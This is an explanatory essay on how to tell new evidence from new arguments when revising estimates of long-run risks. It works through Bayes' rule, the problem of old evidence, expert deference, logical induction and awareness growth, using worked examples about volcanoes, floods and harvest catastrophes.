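# Separating new evidence from new arguments when updating estimates of long-run risk

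## Why a risk estimate changes

An estimate of a long-run risk is the probability someone assigns to a harmful event over a long period, such as a dormant volcano erupting within a century or a pandemic killing a tenth of humanity before 2100. Governments, scientists and professional forecasters may revise their estimates because something happened in the world, such as a swarm of small earthquakes under the volcano. They may also revise them without observing anything new, because they worked out what the old facts implied. A reader who sees only the old and new numbers cannot tell what prompted the change.

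A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability she assigns to it at a given time. Her *information set* is everything she had observed or could readily look up by then. In an *evidence-driven update*, her credence changes because of an observation from outside her earlier information set. In an *argument-driven update*, her information set stays the same, and her credence changes because of reasoning, a calculation, a new hypothesis or the correction of an error.

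A forecaster's information set includes what she could readily have looked up, even if she never did. If she reads a ten-year-old public report for the first time, she learns something, but she is correcting an omission, so the report isn't new evidence. Counting it as new would let anyone present past neglect as news. The definition is imprecise, since people can disagree about whether a paper in an unfamiliar language was readily available.

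### Credence and Bayes' rule

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly people should believe things and how that strength, called credence, should change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms. The first, probabilism, requires that credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities are never negative and sum to one, and that the credence in any claim equals the total for the possibilities in which it is true. The second, conditionalization, requires a person who receives evidence to lower their credence in every possibility it excludes to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one again. Someone who thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another therefore still thinks so afterwards.

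Suppose a geologist thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a quiet fault under a city is active. Out of 100,000 equally likely cases, the fault is active in 100 and inactive in 99,900. A survey then finds a pattern of cracks that would appear in half of the active cases and 5% of the inactive ones. That leaves 50 active cases and 4,995 inactive ones, so her new estimate is 50 out of 5,045, or about 1%.

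Odds make the same calculation shorter. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, which for the cracks is 0.5 divided by 0.05, or 10. Bayes' rule in odds form is then:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

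The prior odds are the odds held before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds held after it. Here, odds of 1 to 999 become 10 to 999, which is again a probability of about 1%.

Strong evidence can therefore leave a hypothesis very improbable. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a course reading from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects about one person in 15,000. In its illustrative figures, 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of a group of eye problems, compared with 7% of people without it. Finding such a problem multiplies a patient's odds of having the syndrome by ten, but the probability that she has it is still under 0.07%. The same ratio of 10 would raise a probability of 50% to 91%. In percentage terms, that looks like a far bigger revision than the geologist's, although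 the evidence is equally strong.

Bayes' rule does not determine the starting credences. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent set, while objective Bayesians also require the credences to be free from bias, for example by being equal for possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart. Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, two people with different starting credences must be certain that their credences will converge as their shared evidence grows without limit. The standard worry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that convergence may take too long. This worry is acute for a risk measured in centuries, because there are few or no direct observations of the event. The starting credence, and arguments about what it should have been, therefore keep much of their influence on the estimate.

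### Six ways for a stated number to move

Consider a householder near a river who puts a figure on the chance that her house floods within ten years.

A new observation can change a risk estimate. Suppose someone estimating flood risk sees the river rise in an ordinarily wet week to a height she thought only a great storm could produce. She had no access to this fact before, and it leads her to raise her estimate.

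A risk estimate can change when someone draws a new consequence from facts she already knew. Suppose a homeowner has always known the heights of the old flood mark on the church wall and of her own cellar window. One evening she compares them, realizes that the old flood would have come in, and raises her estimate of the risk. Philosophers call a fact like the flood mark *old evidence*, and they dispute how a rule that responds only to new evidence can allow her estimate to rise. Textbook Bayesian theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what she believes, so its ideal reasoner would have made the comparison at once. According to the 2001 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians keep this assumption as an ideal that people can only approximate.

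**A new hypothesis.** She realizes that heavy rain could make the sewer back up through the drains even if the river doesn't flood. Her old estimate didn't include this risk because she had never considered it. Thinking of a possibility for the first time is called *awareness growth*. It can also lower an estimate, for example if she realizes that a damp patch she had blamed on the river could have come from a leaking pipe.

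**An estimate can change because someone corrects an error or changes a weighting.** A homeowner whose surveyor said her street was in the "hundred-year flood" zone took this to mean a 1% chance of a flood over the decade. It means 1% in each year, which comes to 9.6% over ten years. A change of weighting is less clear-cut. She might, for example, decide to trust the insurer's map more and her neighbours' memories less. Errors can also lie in the likelihood ratio, as in an example from Orloff and Bloom. Investigators find the blood of two people at a crime scene, one trace of type O, which 60% of the local population has, and one of type AB, which 1% has. The blood is weak evidence that Oliver, a suspect with type O, was absent, although most people would count it against him. If he was there, the findings require only that his companion had type AB, which has a probability of 0.01. If two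 unknown people were there, the probability of one O and one AB is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.83. A juror who works this out should become slightly less suspicious of Oliver than she was before the laboratory results, and she needs no further facts to do so.

**The risk itself can change.** The council builds an embankment upstream, and the householder lowers her estimate. This too is an evidence-driven update, because she learns of the embankment by observation. But while the wet week suggests that her old figure was too low all along, the embankment gives her no reason to think it was wrong for the river as it then was.

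**A change in the question.** A homeowner estimating her flood risk may at first count any water in the cellar as a flood and later count only water above the ground floor. The period her estimate covers can also shrink. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. With a constant hazard rate of 1%, the chance of a flood before a fixed date falls from 9.6% when the date is ten years off to 4.9% when it is five years off, although the house is no safer in any given year. Forecasts of when the next flood will happen can also differ because they answer different questions. At the same hazard rate, the most likely year for the next flood (the mode) is the coming one, because the next flood can come in a later year only if there is none in the years before it. The median, the point by which the chance of a flood reaches one half, is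 69 years away. If she gives the mode in one forecast and the median in the next, her forecast will seem to have moved by almost seven decades even though her estimate of the hazard rate is the same.

Published revisions often combine several of these reasons. If a forecaster writes only that she has "updated", her readers have to work out how much each reason contributed to the change.

### When the news is another person's opinion

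People learn much of what they know about remote risks from other people's judgements, which are hard to classify as new evidence or new arguments. When a respected volcanologist raises her estimate, a colleague who hears of it has made a new observation. But the volcanologist may have changed her mind because of facts the colleague has known for years.

In *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, Roussos (2020) examines how a listener should respond to a stated probability. In his example, a person sees to her surprise that a weather app gives a 30% chance of a hurricane striking London on Thursday. The orthodox Bayesian approach treats the forecast like any other evidence. She compares how likely the app would be to show 30% if a hurricane were coming with how likely it would be if none were, and updates on the ratio. Roussos objects that this requires her to have prior views about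 every figure that any expert might give on any subject. It also makes her answer depend on her own uninformed opinion about hurricanes.

The rival approach is deference, in which the listener adopts the expert's 30% as her own credence. Deference works well if the expert is calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. Roussos thinks it reasonable to treat experts as calibrated even when they fall somewhat short, since the listener will probably still do better than she would with her own guess. He grants, though, that calibration in this sense is no use for events that occur only once, as a global catastrophe usually does. He also concludes that deference models cannot resolve disagreements between experts. For long-run risks, the listener therefore has to judge the expert's reasons. Jurors are in a similar position with forensic experts. Lund and Iyer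 (2024) point out in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* that deciding how much weight an expert's opinion deserves is the fact-finder's task.

An expert can be worth listening to because she has more evidence or because she reasons better about the evidence everyone has. *Deference Done Right*, a paper on the formal rules of deference, includes highly rational agents among the experts a person might defer to, alongside objective chances and the person's own future credences. A highly rational agent may deserve deference even if she has the same information as the listener. In that case, the listener learns the conclusion of an argument by observing what the agent believes.

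Suppose two volcanologists, Ana and Ben, both put the chance of an eruption this century at 1%, and Ana then hears that Ben has raised his estimate to 9%. He may have seen seismic records that she lacks, in which case his new figure stands in for evidence she should want to see. He may have reread papers they both know and noticed an implication that she missed. Or he may have heard Ana speculate at a conference and given her remarks more weight than she did, in which case his estimate partly reflects her own speculation. She may also learn more than his reason when they talk. Roussos observes that experts regularly discuss things that novices have never considered, so a listener can get a fact, a new hypothesis and an opinion from the same conversation.

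### What turns on the distinction

People who update on each other's estimates can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a new study of ash layers favours an eruption with a likelihood ratio of 10. Ana reads it and raises her estimate from 1% to about 9%. A week later she learns that Ben has made the same change. If she treats his change as new evidence of equal strength and multiplies her odds by 10 again, she reaches about 50%. But if Ben was reacting to the same study, she should stay close to 9%. She has learned that another competent reader found the study sound, which justifies far less than another factor of 10.

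Orloff and Bloom show that likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. They add a second sign of Marfan syndrome, the ability to wrap a hand around the opposite wrist so that the thumb covers the nail of the little finger, and give it a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying this by the ratio for the eye problems gives 90, which raises the patient's probability of having the syndrome to 0.6%. This relies on their explicit assumption that the two signs occur independently both among people with the syndrome and among people without it. It is seldom safe to assume the same of expert opinions on a long-run risk, because the experts tend to read the same papers and talk to one another. Even when observations are separate, a second one of the same kind usually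 adds less than one of a different kind would, because the first has already made it likely.

The distinction also affects how to judge a forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster put a risk at 2% in January and at 10% in June. If an observation made in May accounts for the whole difference, the January figure may have been as good as anyone could have given at the time. If she reached 10% through an argument that used only facts available in January, she could in principle have reached it then, and her later reasoning implies that the first figure was too low. If she widened the definition of the event, the two figures do not conflict. An observer can judge short-range forecasts by waiting for the outcomes, but cannot do so for an event that may be a century away, and so must rely more on the reasons for each revision.

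Finally, separating new evidence from new arguments helps in deciding what to do next. A city near the volcano can pay for more seismometers or pay geologists to re-examine the existing ash samples. If the experts disagree mainly about whether magma is rising now, that question is a *crux*, meaning that its answer would change their estimates substantially, and instruments might answer it. If they have the same readings but disagree about how far the behaviour of other volcanoes applies to this one, another year of readings may leave their estimates unchanged. A careful comparison of the volcanoes would probably help more and cost less.

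## Whether an argument alone may change a rational estimate

Geologists who re-examine old ash samples hope to improve their estimate by thinking harder about facts they already have, without making new observations. Textbook Bayesian theory gives them no reason to expect this to work, because conditionalization changes a person's credences only when she becomes certain of something she was unsure of before. The philosopher Clark Glymour used this as an objection to the whole theory in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*, and philosophers have been answering him since.

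### Glymour's problem of old evidence

Scientists often defend a new theory with facts that were already known. Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's established laws of planetary motion, and Einstein argued for general relativity in 1915 from the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts a little with each orbit. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that the pull of the other planets did not fully account for this shift. About 45 arcseconds per century remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 5 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gave a figure of 43. According to Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Einstein wrote that he had heart palpitations when he found the match, and physicists then and since have counted it as very strong support for the theory.

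Glymour argued that Bayesians cannot account for this. Write P(H) for a physicist's credence in general relativity, P(E) for her credence in the known motion of Mercury, and P(H | E) for her credence in the theory on the supposition that Mercury moves in that way. The argument then runs:

1. She is already certain of Mercury's motion, so P(E) = 1.
2. Since she is certain of it, she is also certain of it on the supposition that the theory is true, so P(E | H) = 1.
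3. Bayes' rule gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H).

Her credence in the theory does not change, because a fact that is certain whether or not the theory is true has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them the same. By the same reasoning, the homeowner who compares the old flood mark with her cellar window would be wrong to raise her estimate, since she already knew both heights.

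Nobody is perfectly certain of anything, but removing a small doubt about a fact can change an estimate only slightly. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, proved that conditioning on a fact changes a person's credence in any hypothesis by no more than her initial doubt about the fact. Someone who is 99.9% sure of a fact and gives a hypothesis a 1% probability can raise that probability to at most 1.001% by becoming fully sure of the fact.

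Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) separated two questions that Glymour had treated as one. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for general relativity today, when it no longer changes any physicist's mind. Garber thought one could answer this by asking how learning about the orbit would affect someone who did not yet know about it. The second is how the orbit could raise Einstein's own credence in 1915, when he already knew about it. Asking what he would have thought in other circumstances does not explain why his opinion actually changed. The second question is the one that matters when an argument, rather than new evidence, changes an estimate.

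Garber added that old evidence sometimes should not raise a credence. If a theorist builds a hypothesis to account for a fact, and knows from the start that it will, she learns nothing from the fit because her first credence in the hypothesis already reflects it. Eells agreed in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, but noted that such a hypothesis can still gain support from its simplicity, its likeness to other successful theories or independent evidence. Similarly, if someone designs a disaster scenario around a known near-miss, the fact that it reproduces the near-miss is no reason to raise the scenario's probability further.

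Eells also showed that it can be hard to say what a given fact has contributed to a person's present opinion. Suppose she gives a theory 50% at first, and would give it 70% after learning only fact A, 90% after learning only fact B, and 80% after learning both. If she learns A first, it raises her credence from 50% to 70%. If she learns B first, A then lowers her credence from 90% to 80%. Eells reports a remedy suggested by Brian Skyrms, which is to compare her credence given all the evidence with her credence given all the evidence except A. The first is 80% and the second is 90%, so A counts against the theory whichever fact she learned first.

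### Learning that a hypothesis explains a known fact

Garber blamed the old-evidence problem on the assumption that rational agents are logically omniscient. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen at once that his theory matched Mercury's orbit, but the real Einstein had to do the calculation. Most Bayesians had accepted this idealisation as harmless in a theory of learning from experience, but Garber argued that the old-evidence problem showed otherwise. He also thought it unfair to require logical omniscience. Nobody calls a person irrational for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, and he saw no reason to judge her more harshly for not knowing the smallest prime above one million.

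His solution is to treat the relation between hypothesis and fact as something a person can learn. Let X be the proposition that general relativity entails the known motion of Mercury. Einstein was certain of the motion, but he was not certain of X until he finished the calculation. He could then condition on X in the ordinary way and raise his credence in the theory. Jeffrey developed the same idea in the same volume and proposed renaming the difficulty "the problem of new explanation". Ilkka Niiniluoto made a similar suggestion at about that time.

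The standard axioms require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, and "H entails E" is a logical truth if it is true at all, so a reasoner who obeys the axioms cannot learn it. Garber considered letting people be incoherent for a while, asking only that they repair their credences as they learn. Someone who discovers that H entails E would set P(E | H) to 1 and then adjust her other credences until they are coherent again. He objected that this gives her very little guidance, since she can restore coherence while moving her credence in H either up or down. He chose instead to add each sentence of the form "H entails E" to the reasoner's language as a new basic sentence with no visible internal structure. The axioms then no longer require her to give it a credence of 1, so she can be 30% sure of it and still be coherent. To give the new sentence some of its intended meaning, he required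 that anyone certain of both H and "H entails E" also be certain of E.

*On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2020) summarises Garber's proof. A person can coherently be uncertain about all non-trivial sentences of the form "H entails E" at once. For any such sentence, infinitely many of these coherent sets of credences make E certain and make H more probable once she learns that H entails E. So an argument about old evidence can rationally raise a credence. The proof does not establish that this happens in any particular case, or for anyone with sensible opinions.

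Jeffrey asked when discovering that a hypothesis explains a fact should change the hypothesis's credibility. By Bayes' rule, the discovery supports the hypothesis if it was more likely to occur if the hypothesis was true than if it was false. Newton thought that universal gravitation ought to explain the tides if it was true and quite probably would not if it was false, so finding that it did explain them supported it. Jeffrey contrasted this with a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value for the effect of gravity on the colour of light. Nobody would expect a true theory of acupuncture to do that. The most likely explanation is that the theory contradicts itself and therefore implies everything, so the discovery should lower its credibility.

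Suppose a volcanologist gives a credence of 10% to the hypothesis that her volcano refills from a deep reservoir on a regular cycle. She has known the ages of its ash layers for years but has never calculated whether such a reservoir would produce layers of those ages. She thinks the calculation has a 60% chance of matching the layers if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Out of 1,000 equally likely cases, the hypothesis is true in 100, and the calculation matches in 60 of them. It is false in 900, and the calculation matches in 90 of them. When she does the calculation and finds a match, 150 cases remain. The hypothesis is true in 60 of these, so her credence rises to 40%. If the calculation had not matched, 850 cases would have remained, with the hypothesis true in 40, and her credence would have fallen to 4.7%.

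Her estimate of the danger rises with it. Suppose she puts the chance of an eruption this century at 20% if the reservoir hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. Before the calculation, her overall estimate was 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%. Afterwards it is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 1%, or 8.6%. Her estimate has nearly tripled without any new measurements or fieldwork.

The result depends heavily on the 60% and the 10%, which she had to judge for herself. If her model of the reservoir has so many adjustable settings that it could match almost any set of layers, the calculation might have a 60% chance of succeeding even if the hypothesis is false. The two chances would then be equal, so she should not change her estimate.

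### Objections from Eells, van Fraassen and Howson

Eells thought the general strategy was sound but criticized how Garber and Jeffrey carried it out. Howson reports one of his complaints. In Garber's language, some sentences of the form "if U then V" are obvious tautologies, so the reasoner must give them a credence of 1. Two other sentences, H and E, can have exactly the same forms as U and V, respectively, but Garber treats "H entails E" as basic, so the reasoner may give it a lower credence. The reasoner's credences are coherent only as long as she ignores what the basic sentences mean, which Howson calls "selective blindness".

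van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, doubted that Garber's new sentence means "H entails E" in the first place. Garber's one requirement is that a person certain of H and of the new sentence must be certain of E. But the sentence "H and E are both true" meets that requirement too, and it has nothing to do with entailment. Van Fraassen imagined an old-fashioned Bayesian who insists that every rational change of opinion comes from conditioning on some proposition, names the unknown proposition after H and E, and stops there. Nobody would credit this person with a solution, and yet he could prove Garber's theorems more easily than Garber did.

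A natural way to strengthen the requirement is to add a version of conditional proof, the rule that lets a logician who derives E from the assumption H conclude that H entails E. Applied to credences, the rule would require a person to be certain that H entails E if E is certain given H in every state of opinion she could reach from her present one. Van Fraassen showed that this rule fails when E is old evidence. She is already certain of E, and conditioning never restores a possibility she has ruled out, so E stays certain in every state she can reach. She would therefore have to be certain that H entails E before doing any calculation, whatever H is. "H entails E" would then be equivalent to "either H is false or E is true", which she already knew when she learned E, so Glymour's problem returns.

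The only solution van Fraassen could see was to include states of opinion that she might have held if she had never learned E, and he doubted that anyone could specify those without guesswork. His objection is serious for Garber's formal system but less so for the volcanologist. She doesn't need to settle the logic of the word "entails" to say that she was uncertain whether a particular calculation would give particular numbers.

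Howson objected to the idea that discovering an entailment can confirm a theory. A statement that one sentence entails another is ultimately a statement of pure mathematics, and he found it bizarre that a truth of arithmetic should confirm a theory about the physical world. He also complained that Garber's account contradicts the physicists. Einstein and nearly all his successors thought that Mercury's motion confirmed general relativity, but on Garber's account the confirmation came from the discovery of an entailment. Howson granted that this discovery was almost certainly the immediate cause of the physicists' new confidence, but he distinguished causing a belief from confirming it, since a drug could also make someone more confident in general relativity.

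His own answer returns to objective Bayesianism, an older form of the theory in which a probability is a relation between a claim and a stated body of information, and need not match what any person believes. One can therefore ask how probable Mercury's motion is given general relativity and the rest of physics, leaving the observed motion itself out of that information. General relativity predicted an extra shift of 43 arcseconds and the observed figure was 45, give or take 5, so this probability is about 1. Newton's theory of gravitation predicted no extra shift, and the observed figure was nine error margins from zero, so the probability given that theory is extremely small. The resulting likelihood ratio in favour of general relativity is enormous.

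A large likelihood ratio is not enough to make a hypothesis credible, as Howson showed with a deliberately absurd example. If a fair-looking coin is tossed 100 times, the hypothesis that it is fair gives any exact proportion of heads a modest probability at best. The hypothesis that the coin gave exactly the recorded proportion and that most of the moon is made of green cheese makes the result certain, so it has the higher likelihood. With a more detailed record of the tosses, the ratio can be as large as one likes. The second hypothesis is still not believable, because it was absurd to begin with. General relativity did well because physicists also thought it plausible on other grounds, such as its simplicity and the way it reproduces Newton's law where gravity is weak. The ratio in its favor was so large that its starting probability only had to be more than negligible.

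This calculation works much better for Mercury than for most long-run risks. Howson could treat "general relativity is false" as if it meant "the older theory is true", because physicists took no other rival seriously at the time. The volcanologist can't do the same, because her reservoir hypothesis could be false in many ways, including some that no one has thought of. She can calculate how often the ash layers would look regular by chance if eruptions come at random, but she has no formula for how probable the layers are under all the alternatives together.

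The disagreement between Garber and Howson matters less than it may seem to the question of whether an argument can change an estimate. Both hold that Einstein was right to become more confident in general relativity after his calculation, although he had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for years. They disagree about whether the support for the theory came from the calculation or from the anomaly itself.

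### Comparing a hypothesis with its rivals

Several philosophers have tried to find conditions under which learning that a hypothesis explains the evidence is certain to raise the hypothesis's probability. Jeffrey's condition, as Eva and Hartmann set it out, is that a person's credence in a hypothesis should not fall when she learns that it makes some definite prediction about the evidence, before she knows whether the prediction is right. Jan Sprenger objected that this confuses a useful theory with a probable one. Scientists do well to pursue theories that make precise predictions, but a precise theory rules out more possibilities than a vague one and so has more ways of being false. John Earman offered two replacements for Jeffrey's condition. One comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the other requires scientists to be certain, as soon as they think of a hypothesis, that it makes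 a definite prediction about the evidence.

Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed a more flexible version in 2015. They replaced entailment with explanation, since a hypothesis can account for a fact without strictly implying it, and they brought in the strongest competing hypothesis. A person's credence in H then has to satisfy four conditions:

- H is more probable if it alone explains the facts than if neither hypothesis does.
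- H is more probable if it alone explains the facts than if only the rival does.
- H is more probable if both explain the facts than if only the rival does.
- H is at least as probable if both explain the facts as if neither does.

Anyone who meets all four conditions must raise her credence in H on learning that H explains the facts. But Eva and Hartmann found that the conditions still allow her credence to fall when she learns that only H explains them. Suppose she gives H a probability of 90% if both hypotheses explain the facts, 30% if only H does, 20% if neither does and 10% if only the rival does. These figures satisfy every condition. If she also gives those four situations probabilities of 50%, 10%, 20% and 20%, her overall credence in H is 54%. On learning that H explains the facts and the rival doesn't, she should lower it to 30%. That is plainly wrong, since no other finding about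 which hypotheses explain the facts should favor H more. Eva and Hartmann rule this out by requiring H to be equally probable when both hypotheses explain the facts and when neither does, because they hold that in both cases the facts give no reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other.

They then propose something simpler. What really matters, they argue, is whether H is the *only* available hypothesis that accounts for the facts. Astronomers had tried to explain Mercury's orbit before Einstein. Le Verrier suggested an unseen planet called Vulcan, and von Seeliger a ring of matter around the Sun, but neither was a serious competitor by 1915. Had there been a good rival explanation, Einstein's calculation would have impressed people much less. Eva and Hartmann call the proposition that H is the only available explanation A, and they require only that H is more probable if A is true than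 if A is false. As a scientist becomes more confident of A, her new credence in H is:

new P(H) = P(H | A) × new P(A) + P(H | not A) × new P(not A)

This is Jeffrey conditionalization, a version of Bayes' rule for cases where a person becomes more or less sure of something without becoming certain of it. Suppose the volcanologist's credence in the reservoir hypothesis would be 55% if it were the only available explanation of the ash layers and 5% if it were not. At first she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is the only one, so her credence in the hypothesis is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5%, or 10%. Her calculation succeeds, and she raises that chance to 60%, which raises her credence in the hypothesis to 35%. Then a colleague shows that melting glaciers could have produced the same layers. She lowers the chance that hers is the only explanation to 2%, and her credence in the hypothesis falls to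 6%.

The example suggests a practical check on arguments that a danger is greater than people thought. When someone shows that a worrying hypothesis explains the known facts, one can ask whether a less worrying one explains them equally well. If nobody has checked, the argument is weaker than it looks. Eva and Hartmann admit that their model assumes scientists have a definite credence that they hold the only good explanation. Whether scientists do is a psychological question that would need to be investigated case by case.

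### Prices on unproved claims

All of these proposals start from the ordinary rules of probability and try to accommodate one kind of logical discovery. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts instead from a reasoner who is always partly ignorant of logic. To distinguish this ignorance from ignorance of facts about the world, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a person trying to guess a computer's output. Thinking won't help her if the output depends on a coin toss she didn't see, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, she can work out the answer without observing anything.

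Under ordinary probability theory, she cannot be uncertain about the digit. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "the digit is 7" follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim can never be less probable than something that entails it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices in a market. For every sentence in a formal language there is a share that will be worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 30% means that the reasoner will buy or sell that share for 30 cents. Each day she announces new prices. Meanwhile a slow, mechanical process proves one theorem after another, and traders buy and sell against her prices, using any strategy that a computer can work out in a reasonable time. ("Reasonable" here means polynomial: the time needed on day *n* grows no faster than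 some fixed power of *n*.)

A trader exploits the market if the possible value of her holdings can grow without limit while her possible losses stay within a limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exists. The older standard of rationality was much stricter, requiring that nobody be able to place a set of bets guaranteed to make money from the reasoner. A bookmaker who knows even one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can place such bets, so only a reasoner who knew all of logic could meet the standard.

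The weaker standard still has strong consequences. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and gain 20 cents each time without limit, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle. If an easily recognised series of sentences all turned out to be theorems but the reasoner kept pricing them too low, a trader could keep buying them and collecting as the proofs arrived. The reasoner must therefore learn to price such sentences close to one dollar, often long before anyone has proved them. The distant digits of π have no usable pattern, so the reasoner's credence that a given one is 7 approaches 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues described a computer program and proved that it meets the standard.

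Logical induction thus gives a precise sense in which a reasoner can be rational, be uncertain about the consequences of what she knows, and change her mind by thinking. "Logical Induction" calls it a partial solution to the problem of reasoning without logical omniscience, and an impractical one, because the program wastes computing power, cannot decide what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. The paper lists the use of old evidence among the things a good reasoner should be able to do, but it calls the case "interesting but unclear" and does not claim that the program uses old evidence in the way people would want.

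Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) begin *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* with a question about the twin prime conjecture. Yitang Zhang had proved a result about the gaps between prime numbers that seemed to make this unproved conjecture about such gaps more likely. By how much should a mathematician have raised her credence? Their standard for a rational reasoner, the logical inductor, cannot give her a figure, and one of their theorems helps explain why. If someone changes a logical inductor's prices, which represent its credences, on any finite number of days, the result is still a logical inductor. The standard therefore places no limit on what the reasoner may believe today, or in the next thousand years, as long as her prices come right eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that the way their program arrives at a new price is "not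 very transparent", so it would be hard to tell from it how much a particular argument should count.

### Possibilities that nobody had considered

In the cases so far, the reasoner already had the hypothesis in mind and learned how it relates to the facts. In awareness growth, she thinks of a hypothesis for the first time. Conditionalization cannot handle this change, because it cannot assign probability to a possibility that was missing from the start.

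In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases called *reverse Bayesianism*. When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, she should keep the same ratios between her credences in the old ones. If she gives the new hypothesis a credence of 20%, each old credence shrinks to 80% of its former size. The rule is conditionalization in reverse, because if she later ruled out the new hypothesis, conditioning would restore her original credences.

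A careful forecaster may also assign some probability to what philosophers call the *catch-all*, the hypothesis that something not on her list is true. This keeps her from being certain that her list is complete, but the catch-all is awkward to update because it makes no specific predictions.

Jan-Willem Romeijn and Sylvia Wenmackers built a theory around the catch-all in 2016. In their theory, a new hypothesis takes over part of the catch-all, and the ratios between the other hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. They don't specify the probability of observations under the catch-all. Once a scientist has stated the new hypothesis, she can work out how well it accounts for facts she already knew, and those facts can then support it.

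Howson was not persuaded, because Romeijn and Wenmackers describe their probabilities as a person's rational degrees of belief at a given time. A person who already knows a fact believes it to degree 1, but the calculation requires a lower figure. Romeijn and Wenmackers accept that one might call their method "reverse-engineering" the starting probabilities. In Howson's view, this makes it a version of the counterfactual approach, with the same fault of adjusting the past to suit the result, and it leaves the original problem about Mercury unsolved.

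How a forecaster uses the catch-all can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose a planner is estimating the chance that a catastrophe destroys most of the world's harvest this century. She gives 1% to a huge volcanic eruption as the main cause, 2% to a nuclear war, and 1% to something else, for a total of 4%. Then a colleague describes a scenario she had never thought of, in which a single fungus attacks several staple crops at once.

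She may decide that this is the sort of thing she had in mind when she left 1% for something else. She then gives the fungus 0.6% and keeps 0.4% for whatever else she has missed. Her figures for the eruption and the war do not change, so she now has a more specific idea of where the danger might come from, but her total is still 4%.

Or she may find the scenario so plausible that she assigns it 2% by itself. She can't take 2% out of a catch-all that held only 1%, so she must conclude that she had set aside too little. If she still keeps 0.4% for other surprises, the fungus and the catch-all together take up 2.4%, which leaves 97.6% for the eruption, the war and no catastrophe, down from 99%. Keeping their ratios fixed, she gets about 0.99% for the eruption, 1.97% for the war and 94.6% for no catastrophe. Her total risk estimate has risen from 4% to about 5.4%.

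| | Before | Fungus fits within "something else" | "Something else" was too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption | 1% | 1% | 0.99% |
| Nuclear war | 2% | 2% | 1.97% |
| Fungus | not considered | 0.6% | 2% |
| Something else | 1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Total risk | 4% | 4% | 5.4% |

The fixed-ratio rule does not settle which of these she should choose. Applied strictly, with the old catch-all counted as one of the old possibilities, it would forbid her from raising the total, since the old catch-all would have grown from 1% to 2.4% while the eruption's probability fell. Yet people sometimes find that they badly underestimated what they had not thought of, and it would be strange to call admitting this irrational. But a planner who raises her total whenever she hears a new scenario is treating her catch-all as if it had been empty. If she had set it at a sensible level, many of the scenarios she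 hears later should fit inside it.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that even the ratios between the named hypotheses need not stay fixed, because a new idea can bear on the old possibilities as well as add to them. Suppose the planner considers for the first time that rain might wash most of the smoke from burning cities out of the air within weeks. If so, a nuclear war would do less harm to harvests, while the effects of a volcanic eruption would be much as before. She might reasonably lower her figure for war from 2% to 1% and leave the eruption at 1%, changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:1. She would have made this change without any new observation and without having been careless.

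A defender of the fixed-ratio rule could answer that she took two separate steps. She first became aware of the possibility, which left the ratios unchanged, and then judged how likely it was and what followed from it, which changed them. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that these steps can be separated in general, because becoming aware of a possibility blurs the boundary between a person's old commitments and her new ones. They accept the rule where a new possibility has no bearing on the relative likelihood of the old ones, but deny that rationality always requires it. Ideas about rare catastrophes often concern how one event would lead to another, so forecasters will often face cases where the rule fails.

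### How far an argument should move an estimate

The critics of these theories seldom deny that thinking can justify a change of mind. Van Fraassen rejected Garber's solution but agreed that a person's opinion of a hypothesis improves when she realises that it fits old evidence. He attributed this to our imperfect grasp of what our own beliefs mean. Howson defended the standard axioms, which require certainty about every logical truth, but he compared them to the rules of deductive logic, which nobody considers defective just because people can't see every consequence at once. People learn logical truths by working through proofs, and he thought that being rational includes being able to be convinced by a sound proof. A limited reasoner may therefore revise her estimate because of an argument alone, and she ought to if the argument is good enough.

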